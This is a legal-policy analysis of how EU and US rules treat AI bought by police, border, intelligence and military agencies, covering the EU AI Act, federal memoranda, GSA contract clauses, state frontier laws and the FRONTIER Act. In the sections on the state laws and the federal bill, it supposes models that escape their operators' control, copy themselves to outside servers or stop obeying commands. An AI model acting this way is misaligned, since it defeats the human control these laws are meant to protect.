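The Act allows most police and border systems but classes many of them as high-risk. Annex III lists these under biometrics, law enforcement, and migration, asylum and border control. They include systems used to assess the reliability of evidence, estimate the risk of reoffending, or help officials examine asylum applications. A police force that uses a high-risk system still has the same oversight and record-keeping duties as a hospital that uses one.

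The Act makes its clearest concession to police and border agencies in the rules for the EU database. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, and Article 26(8) forbids them to use one that its supplier hasn't registered. Anyone can read a public hospital's entry, which includes a summary of its impact assessment. Article 49(4) puts police, migration and border entries in a secure, non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. In these entries, the supplier also leaves out its description of the system's data and logic, and the police leave out the summary of their impact assessment.

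The police still have to do the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27(3) generally requires them to send the results to the regulator as well, though they may skip this step if the regulator has authorised the system's early use. The 2026 amendments also let any deployer refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating its contents.

*Article 46*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a regulator authorise the use of a system before anyone has finished checking that it meets the Act's requirements. The authorisation is for a limited period and requires exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. The second paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, lets police and civil protection authorities start without authorisation in an emergency. They must request it during or soon after use, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop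 and discard the results. That paragraph doesn't name border agencies, so they can probably rely on it only when they are doing law enforcement work.

Article 14(5) normally requires two trained people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. According to the preamble, these systems can be less accurate for people of some ages, ethnicities or sexes, or for people with disabilities. Removing the check could therefore put those groups at greater risk of a wrongful stop.

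Article 50 relaxes transparency duties for some law enforcement uses of AI. Deployers must normally tell people when a system infers their emotions or categorises them by biometric features, but this duty doesn't apply if the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime, with appropriate safeguards. Under a similar exception, a chatbot used in an investigation need not disclose that it is an AI, unless it takes crime reports from the public.

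The Act also limits what regulators may see and publish. If a police force or immigration authority builds its own high-risk system, Article 78 keeps the technical documentation on the authority's premises, and only regulators' staff with security clearance may examine it. Regulators must consult the authority that supplied confidential information about such systems before disclosing it, if disclosure could harm public or national security. Article 99(8) also lets each member state decide how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so a force could break the rules without being fined.

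Europol, the EU's police agency, argues that investigators need AI because they have more data than staff could read. The Act justifies secrecy by the risk to criminal proceedings. That risk is a good reason to withhold a suspect's name or a camera's location, but a weaker reason to hide the existence of a risk-scoring tool or a summary of its effects on people's rights, because these seldom reveal anything about a particular case. A police force could publish a general summary and keep the operational details in a closed annex.

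### What the supplier still owes

A company that supplies a high-risk system to the police has nearly all the duties it would have with any other customer. Articles 16 to 21 require it to run a quality management system, keep technical documentation for ten years, and show regulators on request that the system complies. If the company has reason to think the system doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity.

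Some suppliers of biometric systems also need an outside assessment before they can sell them. Under Article 43, when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority does this assessment instead of a private testing body. For these customers, that authority is generally the data protection regulator or a body with similar independence.

This division of duties works less well after the sale. If officers find that a face-matching system makes more mistakes at night, they should tell the supplier, but they may leave out sensitive operational data. The supplier might then know that matches have failed but lack the images it needs to find the cause. It may not have the system's logs either, because it must keep them only if it controls them, and a force that runs the system on its own computers will probably keep them itself.

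The model's developer may also have no separate duties, because face-matching systems usually run on specialised models and the Act's rules for model developers cover only general-purpose ones. Those rules do apply to the model inside the evidence-ranking system from the earlier example. The developer's testing, the supplier's checks or the police force's oversight could therefore reveal a fault in that system, while usually only the supplier and the police could catch one in a face-matching system.

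### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets the current dates for high-risk systems and leaves the ban on live identification in force.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on live identification by police | Since 2 February 2025, with penalties available since 2 August 2025 |
| Duties to tell people about certain AI systems, with the police exceptions | Since 2 August 2026 |
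| High-risk duties for new police, migration and border systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Duties for parts of the EU's large border and police databases supplied before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The grace period for older systems also covers identical copies sold later. If a company sells the first copy of a system in November 2027, other police forces can buy identical copies in 2029 and use them without meeting the high-risk duties until August 2030. A significant design change ends the grace period early, so both the company and its customers have a reason to delay major improvements.

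The last row matters most to border agencies, whose officers rely on shared EU databases of visas, travellers and asylum seekers. The European Commission says these databases' older AI components have until the end of 2030 to comply.

The amendment postponed only the first three parts of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on early use and registration come later in that chapter, so they formally apply already. But they have little practical effect because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. Live identification is an exception, since Article 5(2) already requires an impact assessment, even though the article describing it doesn't yet apply on its own.

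### How an agency could change the rules by changing the label

Some agencies do both police and intelligence work. France's domestic security service, the DGSI, gathers intelligence on terrorism and investigates terrorist crimes for prosecutors. If such an agency runs live facial recognition in a station as part of a criminal investigation, it needs a national law, an impact assessment and a court's authorisation. If it labels the same search as national security work, the search is entirely excluded from the Act, and the agency needs none of these under it.

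Article 5 makes it easier to defend relabelling a police use as national security. It lets police use live identification against terrorist threats that are "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", which is close to the test that Vogiatzoglou says the Court of Justice applies to national security threats. An agency can therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply in a situation where legislators required a court's approval.

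The label wouldn't cover detectives who borrowed the system for a criminal case. But the agency might give them only a name, which they could treat as a tip and confirm by ordinary means. By then the live search would be over, and it would be too late for a court to authorise it in advance.

Border agencies can avoid the ban without invoking national security. Recital 38 in the Act's preamble says that the authorisation rules don't cover live identification for purposes other than law enforcement, even when a police or border authority carries it out. An agency that scans a ferry terminal for people who have overstayed their visas could call this migration control, but if it uses the same cameras to look for people smugglers, the ban applies because that is law enforcement. The preamble also excludes border-control areas from publicly accessible spaces, so the ban doesn't cover the passport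 hall for either purpose.

The migration label removes fewer duties than the national security label. Data protection law still applies, and from December 2027 the agency will have a deployer's high-risk duties, with the concessions for border work. Civil-society groups cited by Vogiatzoglou fear that governments will classify border management as national security, which would remove those duties. She notes that member states have no common definition of national security and may apply the exclusion differently. A regulator could challenge the national security label if it learned of the search, but the Act doesn't require an agency to report searches it carries out for national security.

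## What do US federal rules require when the buyer is a defense, intelligence or police agency?

US federal rules on government AI mostly bind the agency that uses or buys it. Congress has passed no general AI law like the EU's, so these rules affect developers mainly through their contracts with agencies. If an agency is exempt, the developer's only obligations may be those it agrees to with the agency.

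The White House Office of Management and Budget set the general rules in two memoranda of 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. Both are orders within the executive branch, so a later administration can replace them without going to Congress, as these two replaced a pair from 2024.

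The main purpose of the 2025 White House memos was to speed up AI adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". M-25-21 still requires safeguards for uses that could seriously affect people.

### What counts as high-impact AI

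The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or safety. The test depends on how the AI is used, so the same model can be high-impact when an officer uses it to assess asylum seekers but not when a colleague uses it to draft a press release.

Agencies must presume that certain uses of AI are high-impact. The law enforcement list includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces, monitoring social media, tracking vehicles over time and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. Another entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

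The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. If FBI agents treat a face match as one lead among several, the bureau could argue that the match isn't the principal basis for any decision. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, which limits this argument. But the agency that wants to use the system is still the first to judge how much its staff rely on it.

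The EU AI Act lists systems that rank evidence by how reliable it looks, like the police system in the earlier example, as high-risk. The American list has no such entry, so a federal police agency would have to apply the general definition. If investigators read only the top half of the ranking, the system in effect determines which evidence they ignore, and it would be hard to deny that it is high-impact.

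### Seven minimum practices

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven practices. It must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the system's operators, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and let users and the public submit feedback.

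Agencies often can't see a commercial model's code or training data, so the testing rule in M-25-21 directs them to query the service and observe the outputs, or to send the supplier test data and collect the results. These tests could reveal that a model misses details in the middle of long files, even if the developer had never mentioned it.

The impact assessment covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Both work for the agency, which limits the review's independence. There is no outside regulator like the EU's market surveillance authorities. The budget office can ask for reports, but it also wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

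Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. However, M-25-21 doesn't ban any purpose outright. For example, an agency may use live facial recognition to look for a shoplifter in a public square, which the EU Act forbids, if other law allows it and the agency follows the seven practices.

An agency can avoid the practices through a pilot or a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People who encounter the pilot should be able to opt out "when possible", though a suspect would seldom be able to. The chief AI officer can also grant a waiver for a specific application after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that following a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment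 to critical agency operations".

A police agency could use the second ground fairly easily, since it can describe most investigations as critical. But the officer can't delegate the decision, must renew it every year and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy allow.

### A face-matching app for immigration officers

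Mobile Fortify, a phone app, shows how these rules apply to federal law enforcement. Immigration officers use it to photograph someone's face and search government databases for a match. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI uses listed the app as high-impact and deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of the two agencies using it, reported that it was still developing monitoring protocols and would identify possible harms in an impact assessment.

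M-25-21 requires that assessment before deployment. ICE could reply that it had until April 2026 to document compliance, but this is a weak defence for a tool its officers received after the memorandum came out. The later deadline makes more sense for systems that agencies already had, because applying it to new ones would have left the words "before deploying" without effect for a year.

Outsiders could see from the inventory that the work was unfinished. An EU border agency would make the equivalent entry in the non-public part of the EU database, so the American rule is more open on this point.

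Homeland Security has since loosened its own rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that a new provision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses. Experts raised the alarm about the provision. The department must still follow M-25-21, so any waiver of the seven practices has to meet the budget office's conditions. But the department's bans went beyond M-25-21, which bans no uses, and the chief AI officer can now lift them.

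These rules don't bind most American police officers, who work for cities, counties and states, because M-25-21 covers only federal agencies. If a city police force used the same face-matching software, its duties would come from state and local law and the Constitution.

### What agencies must put in their contracts

M-25-22 tells agencies to write some of these needs into their contracts. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them after that date. A contract for an AI system must ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. The agency should also require the supplier to provide enough information for the agency to complete its impact assessment.

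The testing terms are the most demanding. The agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and the supplier must provide enough access and time to do so. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined and the supplier shouldn't be able to see, presumably so that nobody can tune the system to pass. The contract must describe the supplier's own testing and can't stop the agency from sharing the results internally.

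Other protections are optional. The budget office encourages agencies to require that suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. It also says agencies should consider asking for notice of new features. A developer that changes its model every few weeks might therefore have to notify one agency but not another.

These terms give suppliers duties similar to some in the EU Act, but only if the contracting officer writes them into the contract. If an agency omits the testing term, the agency, not the supplier, has violated M-25-22. The memo also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use in its own work, or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

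### Who falls outside the two memoranda

Both memoranda exclude AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these as information systems that are used for intelligence, military command, code-breaking or weapons, or that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Classified systems count too. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll, generally don't, even when the army runs them.

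The memoranda use slightly different tests. M-25-21 excludes AI "when it is being used as a component" of such a system, while M-25-22 excludes AI that an agency acquired for that use. Suppose an army office buys a general assistant to sort job applications and later connects it to a command network. The purchase had to follow M-25-22, so the contract should contain testing rights. Once the assistant is connected, the command doesn't have to follow the seven practices, but the testing rights remain in the contract unless both sides agree to remove them.

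The defence department therefore has no blanket exemption. When a military hospital uses AI to rank patients, it should follow the seven practices, because M-25-21 lists patient risk assessment among the presumed high-impact uses. But the department doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so a patient would have more trouble finding out about the AI used on them than someone stopped by an immigration officer would.

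The same list includes the use of force in attack or active defence where it could seriously injure people. This entry probably has little effect on the military, because weapons are normally national security systems, but it could matter to a civilian agency that used AI to direct armed guards or drones.

Intelligence agencies have a broader exemption. M-25-22 doesn't apply to them, and M-25-21 exempts them from the high-impact rules and the inventory. These exemptions depend on the organisation, so they apply even when the system wouldn't count as a national security system.

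Some agencies are only partly exempt. The FBI is a police agency, but its intelligence branch belongs to the intelligence community. Criminal investigators who use a system to identify a suspect must test it and assess its impact, but the intelligence branch can use the same system to identify the same person without doing either. France's DGSI can change its duties under the EU AI Act in much the same way, by relabeling a search.

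### The 2024 framework for national security systems

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for the excluded systems in October 2024, in a national security memorandum and an accompanying framework. Unlike M-25-21, the framework banned certain uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people.

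High-impact uses that were not banned required minimum practices much like those for civilian agencies. Chief AI officers could waive these practices too.

Some of the bans, such as the one on unlawful discrimination, added little because they covered only conduct that was already illegal. The rule on casualty estimates probably added more, because the laws of war require commanders to take precautions against harming civilians but don't set a testing standard for software.

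It is unclear how much force the framework still has. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind it and ordered a review, rather than a repeal, of the policies that had followed from it. In June 2026 he issued a new AI memorandum to the national security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Neither aim conflicts with the 2024 bans, so neither shows that the bans have ended. Still, developers would be unwise to rely on the bans, since a president can withdraw them at any time and parts of such orders are often classified.

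### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The defence department has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it last revised substantially in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The department must design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

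This phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, along with realistic testing and a legal review. There are exceptions for some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

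The directive may not cover the military command's system in the running example, which reads files and ranks possible targets before officers decide what to strike. If the ranking feeds directly into a weapon's controls, the system could be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, for which the directive also requires testing. If it only produces a list that officers read on a screen, it is probably decision support and outside the directive, even though the model has the same weakness.

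A developer has no right to enforce the directive unless its contract provides one.

### "Any lawful use" in defence contracts

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that passed in July. He also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

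An "any lawful use" clause removes limits that the developer placed on its customer, while the exemptions in M-25-21 and M-25-22 release agencies from duties that the government placed on itself. An intelligence agency can have both the clause and the exemptions. Only other law then restrains the agency, and critics dispute whether that is enough.

If the model still refuses a request that the clause allows, the rest of the contract determines whether the developer must remove the refusal.

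The department's demand soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon insisted on using the company's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the two sides went to court.

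### The March draft of the GSA clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts that other agencies can order from, proposed similar language for the rest of the government. Its draft clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The clause also took precedence over the supplier's policies and commercial terms.

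GSA's draft also said that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or the company behind the model. But GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its parameters. A developer would presumably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked surveillance requests, but could have kept a refusal that came from the model's training. This distinction is odd, since the filter and the training may carry out the same policy.

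The draft allowed the two parties to an individual order to revise the paragraph containing the licence, so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have kept some of its restrictions. It also required suppliers to tell the government within seven days of finding that a change had materially weakened a model's guardrails in ways that affected lawful use, and to give the government a means of human oversight, with a summary of the steps between input and output. The oversight duty resembles the EU Act's design rule for high-risk systems, but it came from a contract and applied whatever the system was for.

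Another term would have made it harder for developers to notice misuse. Suppliers would have had to keep their staff from looking at government data except where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. There are good reasons for this, since the data could include tax records or investigation files. But a developer that can't look at suspicious requests has trouble telling whether a customer is breaking the rules or the model is failing.

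The draft would also have required suppliers to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with rules other than those of the US federal government. A developer that had changed its model to satisfy the EU AI Act, for example, would have had to tell its American customer, though the draft didn't forbid such changes. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), contractors would have had to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract, including those they did not sell to the government.

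### The June draft and the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as pulling back from the sweeping licence. The new draft limited the licence to the contract's purposes and scope of work (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). An agency that bought a model to summarise public comments could no longer rely on the standard licence to use it for surveillance.

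The revised draft also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, and protected suppliers' trade secrets. Its new title, which referred to safeguarding data within large language models, better describes most of its contents.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from the existing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the normal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier and can add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) reports that GSA planned to include it in a 6 November update of its main shared contract.

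Will's account of the changes after June does not mention a return to the March licence. According to Wiley, the clause still overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, so a usage policy yields wherever it conflicts with a right the clause grants. Such conflicts should be less common when the licence is tied to the contract's work, but an agency can still write a broad scope of work, and the usage policy would then have to yield across all of it.

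The final text keeps the seven-day warning about weaker guardrails. Suppliers must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. The government may run its own automated tests of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend the model's use at any time. These powers give the buyer real control over a model's safety, but it can choose not to use them.

The final clause also gives subcontractors duties only if they handle government data, whereas the June draft based their duties on their role, such as developing the model. Nvidia had argued for this change, and its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The change makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but it leaves a gap in safety. A company could train a flawed model, hand it to a contractor that runs it on separate servers,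 and have no duties under the clause because it never handles the data. The prime contractor would be responsible for carrying out the clause but might know little about the flaw.

### Does the clause reach defence purchases?

The clause probably applies when a defense office orders a model through a GSA contract, but not when the department buys under its own contracts. The March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, which includes the military, and made no exception for national security systems. The law firm Alston & Bird says GSA intended the June version for its government-wide contracts. Military offices also order from those contracts.

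The department's own contracts follow a separate procurement regulation, and the January strategy memorandum applies to them directly. A defence office that orders through GSA may therefore start with the narrower licence and then ask for "any lawful use" in its order, and a supplier that refuses could lose the sale.

Under the March definition, a city police force could also have received the licence for any lawful purpose without any of the federal duties in M-25-21, because federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through some GSA contracts.

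### The four customers under US rules

Suppose all four customers from the earlier example are US federal bodies, and the hospital belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

| Customer | Duties when using the system | Rules when buying it |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospital | All seven practices, unless waived | M-25-22, including testing rights |
| Federal police force | All seven practices if the ranking is a principal basis for decisions, unless waived | M-25-22, including testing rights |
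| Intelligence agency | None under M-25-21's high-impact rules; the 2024 framework, if still in force | M-25-22 doesn't apply |
| Military command | None under M-25-21; the 2024 framework, if still in force; Directive 3000.09 if the system is part of a weapon | M-25-22 doesn't apply; "any lawful use" in the department's contracts |

A private hospital or a city police force would have no duties under either memorandum. A federal hospital and a federal police force already have duties, while the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply to their European counterparts.

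The biggest difference from the EU for exempt bodies is that the two American memoranda contain nothing like the duties Chapter V of the EU Act places on developers. If the command's contract doesn't require testing, the command may have to rely on tests the developer ran for other customers, such as the veterans' hospital.

Even if the hospital's own tests reveal the model's weakness, the command may not find out. M-25-22 doesn't require the hospital to tell the developer. Under GSA's March draft, the government "may" share its test results with the supplier.

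## Do other AI laws reach models supplied to governments?

California and New York place their main AI safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful models, not on the organisations that use them. An army or intelligence agency would have no duties under these laws as a user, so it needs no exemption. The developer's duties depend on how much computing power it used and how much it earns, whoever the customer is. But both laws exclude some federal activity from the risks a developer must consider, and a federal contract can also override California's law.

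### What triggers the duties in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified version, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These larger companies send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per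 violation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law and imposes nearly the same duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Its exceptions cover academic research and a state computing consortium, but not companies that sell to governments.

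Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder, if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

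The weakness in the running example would probably not count under these laws. If the model misses a line identifying a building as a school and an officer approves the strike, the model hasn't escaped control or acted without oversight, unless the officer's approval was a formality. The same would be true if the hospital's system overlooked a patient's symptoms. These laws therefore add little protection against ordinary errors, whoever the customer is.

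### What the federal exclusion removes

Under both laws, catastrophic risk does not include a risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Supplying the government does not otherwise exempt a developer. A large developer that supplies the Pentagon must still publish its framework and assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it need not assess what could happen if the military lawfully used the model to attack an enemy's power grid without human supervision.

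The word "lawful" limits the exclusion. If a federal agency used the model for an attack it had no legal authority to make, the exclusion would not apply. But a developer can hardly judge in advance whether a secret operation will be legal, so it may assume that its federal customers obey the law.

The exclusion also covers only the federal government, not city police forces or foreign armies. A developer that sells the same model to the American and British armies therefore has to consider catastrophic risks from the British army's lawful use but not from the American army's. The exclusion is probably limited this way because the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations.

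Accidents are harder to classify. Suppose the American military runs a lawful exercise and the model copies itself to outside servers against its operators' instructions. The more persuasive argument is that the risk came from the model evading control, which the government never chose and which developers are expected to guard against under the laws. The developer could still argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity.

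### How a federal contract can override California's law

Section 5(d) of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), removes any duty that "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a frontier developer and a federal body. The two parties can therefore remove a statutory duty by agreeing to terms that strictly conflict with it.

The word "strictly" should keep the provision narrow. A developer can accept an "any lawful use" clause and still publish a framework. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to put a filter against bioweapons help on every copy of its model, and a defence laboratory's contract required an unfiltered copy, the company could not comply with both. The contract would prevail, and the company would not violate SB 53 by supplying the unfiltered copy.

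The company could avoid the conflict by writing an exception for government customers into its framework. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but largely leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. If the exception were a material change, the company would have to publish it with a justification within 30 days, so the public would probably learn of it.

New York's law has no provision excusing developers because of their contracts. To avoid the state's requirements, a developer there would have to argue that federal law or the Constitution overrides them. That argument might succeed, but the contract's wording alone would not be enough. From January 2027, the same contract could therefore excuse a developer in California but not in New York.

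### A model trained only for the government

Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use. They don't require a public release, so supplying a single agency appears to be enough. A company that trains a model above the threshold only for an intelligence agency would have to publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Under the EU AI Act, it is less clear whether a classified sale places a model on the market.

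The company may redact its report to protect national security or to comply with federal law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full version for five years. The public might see little more than the company's web address and a way to contact it. If the model's existence were secret, federal secrecy law would probably prevent the company from publishing even those details.

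Some government models would avoid these duties altogether or for a time:

- Supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company could delay the transparency report during a genuine military trial.
- New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A separate government version trained in Texas and run in Virginia could fall outside it, even if the company sold its commercial model in New York.
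- A defence contractor that retrains someone else's model probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the contractor itself uses.
- An agency that trains its own model isn't covered in New York, where the definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". California's law doesn't define the word, but a state generally can't regulate how a federal agency trains a model.

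### Incidents on classified networks

Some failures in classified use would count as critical safety incidents despite the federal exclusion. One type of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term that excludes harm from lawful federal activity. But both laws separately list "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no exception for federal use. If a model running a military drone stopped following its operators' commands and injured one soldier, the developer would have to report the incident.

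Reporting depends on the developer learning of the injury. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when it determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. As with incident reports under the EU AI Act, a developer may never hear of a failure on a classified network, and secrecy law may forbid it to report what it does hear. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, which solves neither problem.

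California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if no report goes to California. This is a possible solution because a federal office with cleared staff could then receive the classified reports. New York also allows a federal substitute, but it requires developers to send copies to its own office at the same time, which would recreate the problem.

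SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who learned of a classified failure while working on site could therefore report it to a federal inspector with the right clearance. The protection is less certain if the danger comes from lawful federal activity, because the law's whistleblower section has the same exclusion.

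### The FRONTIER Act and federal pre-emption

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to limit state AI laws. Axios' *AI+ Government* predicted that the administration would probably target the California and New York frontier laws first. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026. Congress can override state laws, which an executive order can't repeal.

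The main bill that would do so is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Larger developers would have more duties than smaller ones. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

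The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from what counts as catastrophic risk. The constitutional reason for the exclusion in state law doesn't apply to Congress, which can regulate both federal agencies and their suppliers, so the exclusion here is a policy choice. Congress could instead require developers to assess catastrophic risks from military use and report them to an official with the right clearance.

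The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents is broader than the states' lists. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its parameters, even if nobody is hurt. If a military model escaped its operators' control for an hour and did no damage, the incident would count under the bill but probably not under the state laws unless the model had also deceived its developer. A federal regulator could also hire staff with security clearances, so it might be able to receive reports that state officials can't.

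Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, wants to add requirements for containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment duty on the developer would help while the developer runs the model. If the military runs its own copy, only the military can contain that copy, so the duty would have to apply to the military as well.

### Anthropic's draft bill

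In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine frontier developers and their models periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

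The reported terms do not make clear whether these rules would apply to a model supplied only to the military. If they did, one federal department might have to block the use of a model that another had ordered. A periodic outside evaluation would still help the military when it bought the same model as everyone else.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

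### Human rights duties under the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds states that ratify it and leaves them to decide how to regulate private companies. It therefore places no direct duties on developers, whether they supply hospitals or armies.

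Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention entirely. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions.

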